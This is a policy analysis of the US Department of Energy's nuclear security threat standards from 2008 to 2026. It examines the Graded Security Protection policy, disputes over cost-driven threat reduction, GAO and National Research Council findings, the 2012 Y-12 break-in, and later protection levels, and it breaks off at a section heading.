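Location matters more when DOE estimates the consequences. An explosion at Livermore or Y-12 would kill more people than the same explosion in the Nevada desert. If DOE graded protection by the harm an explosion at the site would cause, sites in populated areas would need the strictest protection. That would be hard to reconcile with DOE's recent decision to excuse Livermore from the 2005 DBT. A site's surroundings matter much less for theft, because thieves could take the material to any city they could reach.

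### What the studies would have to show

DOE and its critics both relied on technical studies. Podonsky cited studies to argue that requiring denial for all Category I material was unnecessary. Stockton cited studies showing that a crude device was easier to detonate than a locked warhead. Neither named the studies or gave their results. Both men could be right, since some forms of uranium might be very easy to use and others very hard.

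Detailed findings about what attackers could do with each material would help attackers, so DOE has good reason to classify them. Without those findings, outsiders can't tell which materials DOE moved out of denial, how great a difference the studies found, or what the studies assumed about attackers' skills, equipment and time. A group with a trained specialist or help from an employee might be able to use a material that an ordinary gunman couldn't. If the studies assumed less capable attackers than the policy did, the new strategies would be too weak even if the laboratory work was sound.

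If the old rule was denial for all Category I material, grading could only relax it, because no material could move to a stricter class. If GAO's description of the 2003 DBT also applied to the 2005 version, DOE could have used the studies to tighten protection for some materials and loosen it for others. Podonsky gave no example of a material that needed stronger protection under the new policy.

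## Was the threat lowered to fit the budget?

POGO accused DOE of weakening its security standard because DOE could not afford to meet it. "When DOE can't meet its own rules, it changes the rules," Peter Stockton said in POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures*, 13 days after DOE approved the 2008 policy. DOE answered that the intelligence had changed. Both could be right, since the cost could have led DOE to look for grounds to assume a weaker attacker, and those grounds could still have been good.

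### POGO's case

POGO saw the 2008 policy as a repeat of the 2005 cut. In its account, DOE had lowered the standard in 2005 to save money instead of quickly moving the material to fewer places.

POGO said in *Transforming the U.S. Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex for Transition* (April 2009) that on 19 January 2006, seven weeks after DOE issued the 2005 DBT, the head of NNSA concluded that sites could not meet even this reduced standard because of White House budget caps. If so, a senior official had blamed the budget two and a half years before DOE changed the policy. But NNSA told Congress in June 2006 that Livermore would meet the 2005 DBT, and in early 2008 it said that its budget request fully supported the phased work. The head of NNSA may have meant only that sites would miss the 2008 deadline, as most of them did.

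POGO also reported that Y-12 had nearly 300 fewer guards than it needed to meet government standards, because DOE had excused it from the 2005 DBT. POGO had earlier told Lobsenz that DOE had waived even the 2003 DBT there, but the newer account is easier to reconcile with GAO's findings. GAO counted 509 guards at Y-12 in September 2008, so the site would have needed almost 60 percent more. At $24 an hour, 300 full-time guards would cost about $15 million a year in base pay alone. DOE could end the shortage on paper by cancelling the 2005 DBT, without Y-12 hiring anyone.

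POGO's claim that NNSA was using the policy to avoid directions from Congress is weaker. POGO cited a 2007 statement by the Senate Armed Services Committee that sites with weapons-grade material must meet the DBT, and gave Livermore's exemption as its example. DOE granted that exemption in March 2008, five months before it issued the new policy. The exemption shows that DOE would excuse a site from a standard, but not that it would rewrite the standard for every site.

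The timing of the change is better evidence for POGO. Sites had until the end of 2008 to meet the 2005 DBT, but DOE replaced it that August, when five of the six long-term sites had not yet met it. According to GAO, most sites then stopped working towards it. DOE had set a deadline for each earlier DBT but set none for the new policy, which left sites with no deadline for meeting anything stricter than the 2003 DBT. Sites needed time to study the new requirements, but DOE could have given them a later deadline.

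### The case for a smaller attacker

DOE's best argument is that overstating the threat also does harm. Podonsky said sites had built their defences around an attack stronger than any DOE anticipated and had left themselves exposed to other attacks. A site that hires guards to defeat an unrealistically large force also has less money for sensors, or for packing and shipping material elsewhere.

NNSA had to make these trade-offs because it worked within spending limits. Podonsky told the House Armed Services Committee that NNSA balanced all its programmes' priorities within five-year funding targets, and that it funded security adequately "even at the expense of other missions". So money for more guards had to come from other work, such as maintaining warheads or replacing old buildings.

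DOE's explanation has some support from outside the department. In a May 2014 report on NNSA's security reforms, GAO wrote that HSS had reduced some requirements in 2008 to reflect the intelligence agencies' updated assessments of what attackers could do. GAO had no stake in defending the policy, so its statement is stronger evidence than Podonsky's. But GAO gave this explanation as background to a study of later events, cited only the 2008 order, and did not describe any attempt to check the explanation.

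In 2011, DOE and the Department of Defense also updated the government's assessment of threats to nuclear sites. GAO reported that they judged terrorists to be less capable than DOE had assumed in 2008. If they were right, DOE had not lowered the threat too far in 2008 and might have been able to lower it further. However, GAO described the update as at least partly an effort to find unnecessary security costs. The two departments pay for guarding nuclear weapons and material, so they had a financial reason to judge attackers less capable. Their assessment may still have been correct, but it is not independent evidence that cost played no part.

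Podonsky told the House Armed Services Committee in writing that each site's plan for carrying out the new policy had to show a commitment to "minimize recurring costs", reduce the space taken up by nuclear material, make the most of technology and field a guard force that could survive and manoeuvre in a fight. Keeping costs down is a sensible aim for a site deciding how to defeat a given attacker. The cost requirement would support POGO's charge only if DOE had also used cost to decide how strong the attacker should be.

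### What GAO confirmed

In January 2010, GAO confirmed that the threat had been lowered, reporting that the new policy described a "generally smaller and less capable" terrorist force than the 2005 DBT. Until then, the public evidence for this had come mainly from POGO's unnamed sources.

GAO did not say how large the reduction was. It compared the policy only with the 2005 DBT, so its finding does not show whether any site's requirements fell below the 2003 level, as POGO feared.

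GAO also gave no motive for the reduction in its 2010 report. An auditor can compare two classified documents and see that the attacking force has shrunk, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reason was better intelligence or cost. For the 2003 DBT, GAO had asked officials how DOE chose the numbers. For the 2010 report, Congress asked GAO to study the management of the guard forces, and its only question to GAO about threat policy was whether sites complied with the 2005 DBT. The report therefore has no comparable account of how DOE chose the 2008 numbers.

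### How a weaker attacker improves a site's score

The invented site whose effectiveness rose from 0.54 to 0.81 against a smaller force also shows why such a change is worth so much money. Suppose the site, with its 0.9 chance of a timely alarm, keeps 30 guards on duty at all times, and DOE requires effectiveness of at least 0.70. Keeping one more guard on duty around the clock costs $210,000 a year in base pay, as calculated earlier.

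| Assumed attackers | Guards on duty | Chance that guards win after a timely alarm | Effectiveness | Meets the standard? | Change in yearly base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.54 | No | None |
| 12 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Yes | $2.1 million more |
| 8 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes | None |
| 8 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Yes | $1.05 million less |

The site fails against 12 attackers and would need ten more guards on duty to pass. If DOE reduces the assumed force to eight, the site passes with its current 30 guards and would pass with five fewer. But 12 attackers would still beat those 30 guards 46 percent of the time.

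Assuming less capable attackers can have the same effect. Suppose a site's fence sensors detect 80 percent of intruders and an alarm on the vault door detects 90 percent of the rest, but guards need 90 seconds to reach the vault. The door alarm comes too late to stop attackers with explosives, who get through the door in 60 seconds, but in time to stop attackers with only cutting tools, who need 180 seconds. If DOE stops assuming that attackers have explosives, the site's calculated chance of a timely alarm rises from 80 percent to 98 percent with the same fence, door and sensors.

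Whether the site should hire the ten extra guards depends on how many attackers are likely. Against 12 attackers, the guards raise the site's effectiveness by 18 percentage points, from 0.54 to 0.72. Suppose that against eight they raise it by 4.5 points, from 0.81 to 0.855. The average gain is then about 11 points if half of all attacks would involve the larger force, and about 6 if one in ten would.

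A manager could reasonably buy the guards in the first case and spend the $2.1 million on something else in the second. DOE needed the intelligence agencies to tell it which case was closer to the truth.

### What happened to spending

Security spending did not drop sharply after August 2008. Before DOE issued the policy, NNSA had requested $737 million for security for fiscal year 2009, 7.7 percent less than the year before. NNSA attributed the decrease to lower construction needs. It then requested $749 million for fiscal year 2010, 1.9 percent more than Congress had provided for 2009, according to NNSA's *FY 2010* budget outlook.

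The two requests differ mainly in what NNSA planned to do with the money. In both, NNSA promised to maintain the 2003 standard, but in the 2009 request it also promised to phase in the 2005 DBT, which the 2010 request replaced with carrying out the new policy. NNSA was asking for slightly more money in the 2010 request but no longer had to use it to meet the 2005 DBT.

GAO published a longer series of NNSA's physical security budgets. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and they generally leave out construction, so they differ from the requests.

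| Fiscal year | NNSA physical security budget (millions) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $728 | – |
| 2009 | $690 | down 5.3% |
| 2010 | $721 | up 4.5% |
| 2011 | $666 | down 7.6% |
| 2012 | $680 | up 2.2% |
| 2013 | $643 | down 5.4% |
| 2014 | $665 | up 3.4% |

The average for 2009 to 2014 was about $677 million, 7 percent below the 2008 peak, and the fall was larger after inflation. But two years after DOE issued the policy, the budget was still within 1 percent of that peak, and NNSA had other ways to save. For example, it finished removing Livermore's most dangerous material in September 2012, which it expected would save about $40 million a year. Its budget fell by $37 million the next fiscal year, close to the expected saving, although government-wide spending cuts in 2013 may also have contributed.

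The National Academy of Sciences' *Risk-based approaches to security at DOE nuclear weapons facilities* gives National Research Council figures for security spending across the whole department, which rose almost 70 percent, from $550 million in 2002 to around $930 million in 2010. Security remained expensive after the policy changed, but these figures do not show how the policy affected spending, because DOE had raised its security standards sharply between 2002 and 2008 and the comparison has no figure for 2008.

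None of these figures measures the most important possible saving, the money DOE would have spent under the 2005 DBT but no longer had to. In the example, the site that keeps its 30 guards has the same budget before and after the change, but it has avoided a $2.1 million increase. A flat budget therefore fits POGO's charge if DOE wanted to avoid future spending, and it also fits DOE's account if the 2005 DBT had required guards that sites did not need.

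Estimates of the avoided costs are rough. The extra guards at Y-12 would have cost about $15 million a year in base pay. Lobsenz wrote that DOE and Congress had balked at "tens of millions of dollars" in further spending. GAO's 2005 estimate of $400 million to $600 million was much higher, but it covered meeting the stricter 2004 DBT at five sites outside NNSA.

NNSA's long-term budget plans complicate the budget explanation. In early 2008, NNSA expected its weapons account, which also pays for security, to grow from $6.6 billion in 2009 to almost $7.5 billion in 2013. By May 2009, it expected the account to shrink slightly, from $6.38 billion in 2010 to $6.34 billion in 2013. The tighter plan cannot have caused the 2008 policy because it came afterward. Still, the account covers far more than security, and most sites did not meet the 2005 standard even while NNSA was planning for growth.

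DOE could also save money by defending less ground, which was POGO's preferred remedy. Thomas D'Agostino, then head of NNSA, told the House Armed Services Committee in May 2009 that a new uranium building at Y-12 would let it shrink the high-security area from 150 acres to 15. He expected to save more than $200 million a year at the site. Much of that must have come from sources other than guards' base pay, which totaled only about $25 million for all 509 guards.

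Such projects take far longer than rewriting a policy. NNSA (2026) announced only in June 2026 that it had finished removing about 70 acres from Y-12's high-security area, with projected savings of $300 million to $500 million. DOE could not have used such a project to meet a deadline at the end of 2008. But it could have kept the standard and admitted that the sites would be late, as Stockton's complaint about changing the rules implies it should have.

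### The savings NNSA claimed in 2010

Lobsenz reported that NNSA expected new security policies to save tens of millions of dollars, partly through "more realistic terrorist threat assessments". NNSA made this claim almost two years after the 2008 policy and about different documents, although it sounds like an admission about that policy.

The announcement Lobsenz described matches one that Nextgov reported in July 2010 in *U.S. nuke agency announces new cyber, physical security controls*. NNSA adopted the new rules on 2 July after a yearlong review, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S. nuclear safety agency unveils new data, physical security controls*. An online NNSA record (2010) gives the same date for the agency's information security policy, NAP 70.4. GAO identified the other policy as NAP 70.2, on physical protection, and said that each replaced a DOE manual.

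Neither policy set the number or strength of the attackers, which DOE's 2008 order still defined. Most of the main changes GAO listed concerned classified information. For example, staff in locked areas could leave secret documents out while they went to lunch, and sites no longer had to keep track of some removable drives. Any savings from a more realistic view of terrorists must have come from elsewhere. NNSA may have expected them from sites applying the 2008 order, or from the wider security review it had begun in 2009.

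If NNSA was counting on the 2008 order, the claim shows that it expected the weaker attacker to save money, but not that DOE chose a weaker attacker for that reason. Lobsenz also listed greater flexibility for sites and fewer controls on electronic media as sources of the savings, but did not say how much of the total came from each source.

Some of NNSA's "savings" might never have appeared in a security budget. A 2009 Livermore study described by GAO estimated that relaxing the rules on locking up documents could prevent up to $48.5 million a year in lost productivity. That figure is the value of employees' time, so the laboratory could recover all of it without spending less on guards.

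In 2011 and 2012, NNSA teams looked for direct savings in security spending at six of the agency's seven sites and identified about $53 million in potential savings. But the teams concentrated on measures that did not directly protect Category I material, so most of these savings probably had little to do with the size of the attacking force. Sites did not make all the recommended cuts. Los Alamos reported saving nearly $700,000 in fiscal year 2013, but another NNSA programme then took over the cost of a guard post that the laboratory had agreed to close. GAO concluded that the overall effect on costs was difficult to assess.

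### What would separate the two explanations

Cost was probably one reason DOE reconsidered the 2005 standard in 2008, since Podonsky had told Congress that March about both the standard's expense and the dated intelligence behind it. It is harder to tell whether cost also determined the number of attackers DOE chose.

DOE's explanation would be more convincing if the intelligence agencies finished their reassessment before DOE began drafting its new numbers. Podonsky said the agencies had reassessed the threat but did not say when. DOE had worked in the opposite order before, drafting its graded approach in 2002 before the agencies released their estimate.

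It would also help to know whether DOE followed the reassessment in 2008 or went below it, as it had gone below the agencies' estimate in 2003. If DOE followed it, POGO would have to argue that the agencies themselves had lowered their estimate to fit the budget. If DOE went lower, new intelligence could not fully explain the cut.

The timing of DOE's cost estimates also matters. Any department would work out the cost of a standard after choosing it. A memo listing several force sizes and their costs for the Secretary to choose from would be much stronger evidence for POGO's claim. GAO's auditors never found such a direct link between cost and force size for the 2003 DBT.

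Finally, DOE could compare the changes site by site. Lobsenz's sources said that the policy drew on new analyses of the threat to particular sites. One might expect such analyses to raise the assumed threat at some sites and lower it at others, while a cut made to save money should be largest where meeting the 2005 DBT would have cost the most. POGO reported cuts at some sites but no increases. Even if the largest cuts were at the sites with the highest costs, that would not prove POGO right, because meeting the 2005 DBT would also have been expensive at a site where DOE had overstated the threat.

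## The policy in practice, 2008 to 2012

Three years after DOE issued the 2008 policy, Y-12 still did not fully comply with it. GAO reported in 2014 that NNSA's security chief had told the site in December 2011 to stop working toward compliance, because DOE was drafting a revision that would probably make the expense unnecessary. In July 2012, three protesters cut through Y-12's fences and reached the outer wall of its main uranium store.

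### A standard without a deadline

DOE set no deadline for the new policy and told sites to keep meeting the 2003 DBT while they studied it. As a result, most sites kept using a standard that DOE had first replaced in October 2004.

Each site had to plan its move from the 2003 DBT, or from whatever level it had reached, to the new standard. At first only the Deputy Secretary could approve these plans. According to a Department of Energy memo, the Deputy Secretary later delegated this authority as part of the department's security reforms, and the head of the Office of Nuclear Energy took over approvals for that office's sites. Approving officials still had to consult HSS and report any disagreement to a superior. Delegation may have sped up approvals, but it also moved the decision closer to the offices that would have to pay for the guards.

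GAO checked that the six long-term sites had approved security plans and looked for HSS inspections that had tested those plans. Inspectors had tested almost all of the plans, and guards performed effectively in most of the inspections. In 2008, however, inspectors rated the guards at one site, which GAO did not name, as "needs improvement", meaning that the guards met only part of the site's protection needs or that inspectors doubted whether they met them.

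The result is fairly reassuring about the 2003 DBT, but it doesn't show how well any site would have done against the 2008 policy. GAO also left out Livermore, whose guards had received the lowest rating in April 2008, because the laboratory was going to lose its Category I material.

Guards could not always carry out an approved plan. In 2007, DOE's Inspector General found that Pantex had not properly trained its guards to use a grenade launcher that was central to the site's defence. A follow-up inspection in 2008 found similar problems at several other sites. GAO added that some sites had bought advanced weapons without working them into their response plans.

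Sites also had reasons to move away from the mobile guard force that DOE wanted. In September 2008, 301 of Y-12's 509 guards held positions defending fixed posts, and only 161 held mobile combat positions. Los Alamos had no fixed-post positions at the time, but within a year it had converted 189 of its 281 mobile positions to fixed-post ones. Some of those guards may already have been defending fixed posts, so the conversion may have changed mostly their job titles. In June 2009, a DOE study group recommended relying on fixed-post guards as much as response plans allowed, so that older guards who could no longer pass the harder fitness test could keep working.

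### What the National Research Council advised

As sites worked on their plans, a National Research Council committee was studying whether DOE could improve how it set its security. The National Academies' *Statement of Task* describes the DBT as DOE's existing "risk-based approach". The committee was to consider what other methods, including probabilistic ones, could add to it, how other agencies and the nuclear power industry used such methods, and whether DOE could take account of deterrence.

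Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to judge the safety of nuclear reactors. They list the ways equipment can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and multiply the probabilities along each chain of failures that could lead to an accident. They can estimate how often a pump fails because many pumps have run for many years, but DOE has no comparable record of raids on weapons plants. Unlike equipment, attackers can also look for a site's weakest point and change their plans when the site strengthens it.

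The National Research Council therefore advised DOE not to design its security this way "at this time". It still thought some of the techniques, such as working systematically through what could go wrong, could help a site find weaknesses and decide where to spend limited money.

It also concluded that no risk method could determine how much DOE's nuclear security should cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better sensors would cost $5 million a year and raise a site's effectiveness from 0.80 to 0.85, and that a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage. The sensors would prevent an expected $50 million of damage a year, ten times their cost, if an attack came once every 100 years on average, but only $500,000, a tenth of their cost, if one came every 10,000 years. An analyst can't say whether the sensors are worth buying without knowing how often attacks will come.

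The National Research Council said that the government had to decide how much risk to accept, and that the decision rested partly on nontechnical considerations. Better calculations might have made clearer what risk DOE was accepting, but they could not have settled DOE and POGO's argument over the budget.

Much of the committee's advice matched the aims that Podonsky had given for the 2008 policy, but it went further in several places.

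| Subject | The 2008 policy, as Podonsky described it | The National Research Council's advice in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of attacks | Vary the attackers' methods, route, objective, knowledge and inside help | Consider a plausible range of objectives, capabilities, strategies and tactics, including from the attackers' point of view |
| Tactics | Test defences against methods that intelligence agencies had reported terrorists using | Also use creative techniques to invent scenarios |
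| Parts of the defence | Evaluate the separate parts | Study how the parts interact and depend on one another |
| Deterrence | No mention in his answer | Have DOE headquarters define a strategy for the whole weapons complex |
| Accepting risk | Managers responsible for the sites decide | Make the process clearer and faster |

Inventing scenarios matters because reports of past attacks cover only what terrorists have already done. A list of reported methods compiled in August 2001 might well have left out flying hijacked airliners into buildings.

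Studying how the parts of a defence interact can reveal weaknesses that testing each part separately would miss. A camera and a patrol may each look adequate alone, but if the patrol relies on the camera to know where to go, losing the camera also weakens the patrol.

The committee called the threat that DOE required sites to defeat "formidable" and said the emphasis of DOE's security was "out of balance". Since the 2008 policy was by then in effect, the word "formidable" suggests that even the reduced attacking force was serious. In its public advice, the committee did not say whether DOE should have made that force larger or smaller.

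The public version gives the committee's recommendations but leaves out the findings behind them, which the committee judged too sensitive to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell which attacks the committee thought sites had overlooked. One member dissented in the full version, stressing that a single body needed both the responsibility and the authority to direct security.

### Three protesters at Y-12

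Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists, including an 82-year-old nun, entered the Y-12 site and headed for the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, the new storage building that POGO had expected to help Y-12 meet the 2005 DBT. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), guards first saw the activists in person only after they had cut three fences around the building. The activists marked the outside with spray paint and human blood and hit the wall with a hammer.

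Guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. The fixed camera covering that area had been broken for about six months. An officer inside the building used a movable camera instead, which the rules did not allow, and failed to notice the trespassers even though the camera showed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers.

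The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle for a time, talking to a supervisor on a cell phone. He told investigators that he noticed the trespassers only when they walked up and surrendered. He then got out but did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things from their backpacks. A supervisor eventually arrived and secured the scene.

Another security feature, which the DOE Office of Inspector General did not name, was broken, and nobody knew for how long. If it had been working, it would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Staff had tested only whether the device was sending a signal, not whether all its functions worked.

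When equipment broke, Y-12 used stopgaps, such as sending an officer to check an alarm when a camera was out. False alarms made this hard to sustain. Representative Loretta Sanchez of California put them at hundreds a day, according to the House Armed Services Committee's record of a September 2012 hearing, *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). If there were 200 a day and each took five minutes to check, they would take up almost 17 hours of guards' time every day.

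### Good marks on paper

Senior NNSA officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they had considered Y-12 one of the most innovative and best-performing sites in the complex. For fiscal year 2011, NNSA rated the main contractor's security work "excellent", which helped the company earn $51 million in incentive fees. Sanchez said that the contractor had drafted its own evaluation.

Some of the favourable evidence was correct but incomplete. In May 2012 HSS tested Y-12's alarm system and found it very likely to detect intruders. The system did detect intruders in July, but the guards did not recognise the alarms as a real intrusion.

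Both NNSA and the contractor received a daily list of broken equipment. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, they never worked out how the failures on the list, taken together, affected the security of a building or area. The National Research Council had this kind of weakness in mind when it told DOE to study how the parts of a defence depend on one another.

The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that on the night of 29 August 2012, during the inspection after the break-in, an HSS inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test in a Y-12 patrol vehicle. Guards were due to take the test the next day, and HSS had to suspend testing to rewrite it.

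### Was the assumed attacker too weak?

The break-in does not show whether DOE had assumed enough attackers in 2008. The three protesters showed no wish to fight and were far weaker than any force in a DBT, and a site that responds so poorly to them might fail against a force of any size. The protesters also never got inside the building, which Sanchez called extremely robust. Terrorists would still have had to break into it, and the guards might have responded faster to gunfire or an explosion than to hammering.

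But the break-in shows that a site's effectiveness can fall sharply without any change in the attackers. In the earlier example, the site's effectiveness is 0.81 against the smaller assumed force. If broken cameras and slow guards cut its chance of interrupting an attack from 0.9 to 0.6, its effectiveness against that force falls to 0.54, the same as against the larger force when everything works. A site could therefore meet the standard in its plan but be as weak in practice as a site that fails it.

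A stricter DBT would not have fixed the camera or the officer's failure to look outside. It might have required more guards, but several were already close enough to see or hear the protesters and misunderstood what was happening.

Before NNSA finished the storage building in 2008, it dropped plans for an extra barrier to slow intruders. One official told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the building was strong enough without it, while others blamed the budget. Y-12 had similar barriers elsewhere in its protected area, and the Inspector General thought one at the storage building would have complicated or delayed the intrusion, or perhaps prevented it. No public account links this decision to the number of attackers DOE assumed.

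### The 2008 policy and the later reforms

From 2009 to 2012, DOE and NNSA also changed how they supervised the contractors who ran the sites. Officials wanted to cut unnecessary costs, remove rules that slowed work, and make federal oversight less intrusive. These reforms overlapped with the 2008 policy's implementation but did not define the attacker that sites had to plan for.

GAO reviewed the reforms in its 2014 report. Its auditors visited three NNSA sites, contacted the other four by telephone and interviewed officials and contractors about the benefits and risks. They concluded that the reforms may have helped control costs and improve productivity, but may also have increased risks, especially at Y-12. The conclusions were tentative because NNSA had little data on the benefits and much of the evidence came from interviews.

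One reform gave contractors more authority to accept security risks, partly through NNSA's July 2010 rules on physical protection. HSS warned in a March 2012 draft study that the rules delegated too much and did not clearly separate federal authority from the contractors'. NNSA's security chief replied in April that the rules did separate them. After the break-in, Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman sided with HSS. He told the House Armed Services Committee in writing that overly broad delegation had partly caused the incident and that NNSA would rescind the rules.

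At Y-12 the contractor decided which repairs were urgent and which stopgaps to use. Neile Miller, NNSA's second-ranking official, wrote that stopgaps were often cheaper than repairs and that the contractor had too little incentive to fix problems immediately. The site's analysts judged each stopgap separately. Federal officials at the site told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they could no longer intervene if the contractor had identified a problem and put a stopgap in place.

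DOE and NNSA also did fewer of their own inspections. From 2010 to 2012, HSS replaced its full inspections of NNSA sites with narrower reviews, partly so its staff could work on the reforms. It issued fewer formal findings, which sites had to answer with a correction plan, and more suggestions, which they could ignore. HSS resumed comprehensive inspections in April 2012 but did not inspect Y-12 until after the break-in.

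Sanchez cited a Washington Post account of a DOE review that found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards at Y-12 two years before the break-in. HSS reviewed Y-12's guards in 2010, though it isn't clear that this was the same review. If the account is right, DOE knew about these problems but did not make anyone act on them.

The table separates the main changes and the evidence connecting each to the break-in.

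| Change | Where it came from | Evidence that it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller assumed attacking force | 2008 policy | No public finding that it did |
| No deadline for the new standard | 2008 policy | Y-12 was not fully compliant in 2011, but GAO did not say what was missing |
| End of work towards full compliance at Y-12 | NNSA order of December 2011, in expectation of a weaker threat | GAO said it may have encouraged greater risk |
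| More authority for contractors to accept risk | NNSA rules adopted in 2010 | HSS and Poneman both said it contributed |
| Fewer federal inspections and more reliance on contractors' own reports | Reforms of 2009 to 2012 | GAO said aspects of this approach probably contributed |

The December 2011 order is the closest link between the assumed attacker and what happened at Y-12. NNSA's security chief wrote that full compliance would complicate plans to cut the guard force substantially once DOE revised its policy. The same month, NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget. The guard contractor then ended nightly patrols inside the site, reduced its roving patrols, and later announced plans to cut 70 people.

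Headquarters officials attributed the reductions mainly to changes in the area Y-12 had to protect and to better technology. But some of the technology was broken, and the repair backlog had grown partly because Y-12 had its maintenance workers installing new equipment under an $85 million security improvement programme. NNSA was relying on equipment to replace guards before the site could keep it working. It is unknown whether another patrol would have caught the protesters.

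Neither the 2008 policy nor the reforms alone can explain the failure. DOE applied the policy to all its sites with Category I material, and NNSA applied the reforms across its own sites. But GAO reported that an HSS-led review after the break-in had found the problems concentrated at Y-12. The reviewers judged the other sites' protection adequate against terrorists and thought the other NNSA sites would probably have stopped a similar intrusion. DOE correspondence shows that four security experts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, helped review several Category I sites after the break-in, probably as part of the same review.

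Pantex, which NNSA also ran, treated its cameras as critical equipment, while Y-12 gave them a lower priority that allowed repairs to wait. Pantex also required federal approval for stopgaps. Other sites softened the reforms. Los Alamos rejected 5 of 24 recommendations from a cost review, partly because it thought they would increase risk, and some federal field offices kept doing their own inspections. These differences suggest that much depended on how local managers carried out the reforms.

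The policy and the reforms could still have made each other riskier. GAO noted that the 2008 policy gave NNSA and its sites more flexibility in designing their defences and evaluating how well they worked. Outside inspection therefore became more important, because a site could misjudge its own defences or choose tests that favoured them, but DOE reduced full inspections less than two years after giving sites this flexibility.

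### Cost ahead of performance

In August 2012, NNSA's head set up a task force under Brigadier General Sandra Finan of the Air Force to examine how the agency managed security. According to GAO, Finan told a House subcommittee in March 2013 that NNSA's leaders had let a culture develop that emphasised containing costs "to the detriment" of security. She also said that NNSA's earlier attempts to fix its security had not put enough emphasis on whether that security worked.

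The Y-12 evidence supports her, since the site had used cheap stopgaps instead of making repairs and had cut patrols when money was tight. But Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012, and repairing a camera would have taken only a tiny part of that. The trouble was partly that managers had stronger reasons to control spending than to check whether equipment and guards could do their jobs.

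Finan was describing how NNSA ran its security programme, whereas HSS had written the 2008 policy. Her testimony makes it more plausible that cost influenced security decisions in the department, but it is not evidence of how HSS chose the number of attackers. GAO similarly wrote that concerns about cost and productivity had at times driven NNSA's management, with little data to show what the agency gained.

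Finan's task force wanted NNSA to set a clear plan for its security programme before making other changes. NNSA instead split its headquarters security office into two parts in 2013 and reunited them in February 2014. It also started and then dropped a programme of security inspections. Some NNSA officials described the period after the break-in as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional". GAO recommended that NNSA write the plan, and NNSA agreed to finish it by the end of 2014.

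The break-in also led DOE's HSS to stop its effort to issue revised assumptions about the attacker, which NNSA had expected to reduce security costs, and to begin reworking them to account for what had gone wrong at Y-12. The 2008 policy was still in force in March 2014.

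## The return to a design basis threat, 2016 to 2026

DOE cancelled the Graded Security Protection policy on 23 November 2016 and replaced it with Order 470.3C, which restored the old name, "Design Basis Threat". The public notice for the order lists a date, a classification and a contact for copies, but gives no reason for the change. DOE does not appear to have explained the decision publicly elsewhere, or to have said whether the new order assumes more or fewer attackers.

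The order may have resulted from the revision that DOE reworked after the Y-12 break-in. That wouldn't show whether the threat became stronger or weaker, because DOE had begun the revision expecting a weaker attacker and then returned to it with Y-12's failures in mind.

DOE has published more about the rules that depend on the DBT. Under those rules, it continued to grade protection by asset after it dropped "graded" from the policy's title. In August 2026, it told every part of the department outside NNSA to identify its own potential attackers.

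### Revisions in 2020 and 2024

DOE first revised the order on 9 September 2020. The best public account of the changes is *Office of Security Policy Update* (2021), a set of slides by Mark Hojnacke, the head of DOE's security policy office. He told DOE's contractors that the revision reflected the latest information from the intelligence agencies, but the slides don't indicate whether this raised or lowered the threat.

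Hojnacke also listed a new drone scenario and changes to the "existing Graded Threat Axis". He did not define the axis, but the name suggests a scale on which the assumed attacker is stronger for more dangerous assets. The axis already existed in 2020, so DOE must have been grading the threat in some form before then.

The 2020 revision also set department-wide thresholds for "unacceptable" and "high" radiological consequences, which keep sites from each using their own. GAO had criticised the 2003 DBT for judging radioactive releases only by the immediate dose, and it isn't publicly known whether DOE now counts later cancers and contaminated land.

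A second revision followed on 23 February 2024. According to the notice for the Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2024), the order now comes in two versions, one classified and one sensitive but unclassified. The notices for earlier versions mention only a classified text. While DOE was drafting this revision, *Office of Security Policy Update* (Hojnacke, 2023) listed 11 topics for it, including vehicle bombs, stand-alone drone attacks, the threat axis and the acceptance of risk. DOE has not published its decisions on any of them.

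### Eight levels of protection

The DBT sorts what DOE protects into eight protection levels, from PL-1, the highest, to PL-8. DOE built its August 2021 order on physical protection around these levels. The order took more than two years to write and drew over 2,500 comments, according to Golden's *DOE O 473.1A Physical Protection Program*, a briefing from the same policy office.

The DBT itself defines the top four levels. The table's entries for their contents are inferred from the 2021 order, which required PL-1 to PL-3 assets to be in the type of area DOE uses for Category I material, and PL-4 assets to be in at least the type it uses for Category II.

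| Level | What it covers | Analysis required |
|---|---|---|
| PL-1 to PL-3 | Probably nuclear weapons and Category I material | Vulnerability assessment |
| PL-4 | Probably Category II material | Vulnerability assessment |
| PL-5 | National critical infrastructure; targets whose sabotage would do harm beyond the site | Security risk assessment |
| PL-6 | Critical programme assets; targets whose sabotage would do harm within the site | Security risk assessment |
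| PL-7 | Category III and IV material, classified documents, government property | Usually a local analysis |
| PL-8 | Employees, contractors and the public on DOE property | Compliance with DOE's rules, and planning for an active shooter |

If the inference is right, a site with either 4 or 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in metal would need a full vulnerability assessment. A site with half a kilogram, which is Category III, would normally need neither kind of formal assessment.

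DOE also set minimum requirements that applied whatever an assessment found. A vault for nuclear material had to resist a break-in for at least as long as eight inches of reinforced concrete would. PL-1 storage built after July 1994 had to be underground.

For PL-1 to PL-4, sites had to plan for denial or containment, with guards ready to retake or pursue the material. DOE did not publicly say which strategy applied to which level, so outsiders can't tell which Category I material still requires denial. One clue is that DOE's *Safeguards and Security Planning* (2024) lists material "of improvised nuclear device concern" separately from material "of theft concern". DOE would need this distinction to reserve denial for the most dangerous material.

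### When a lighter assessment is enough

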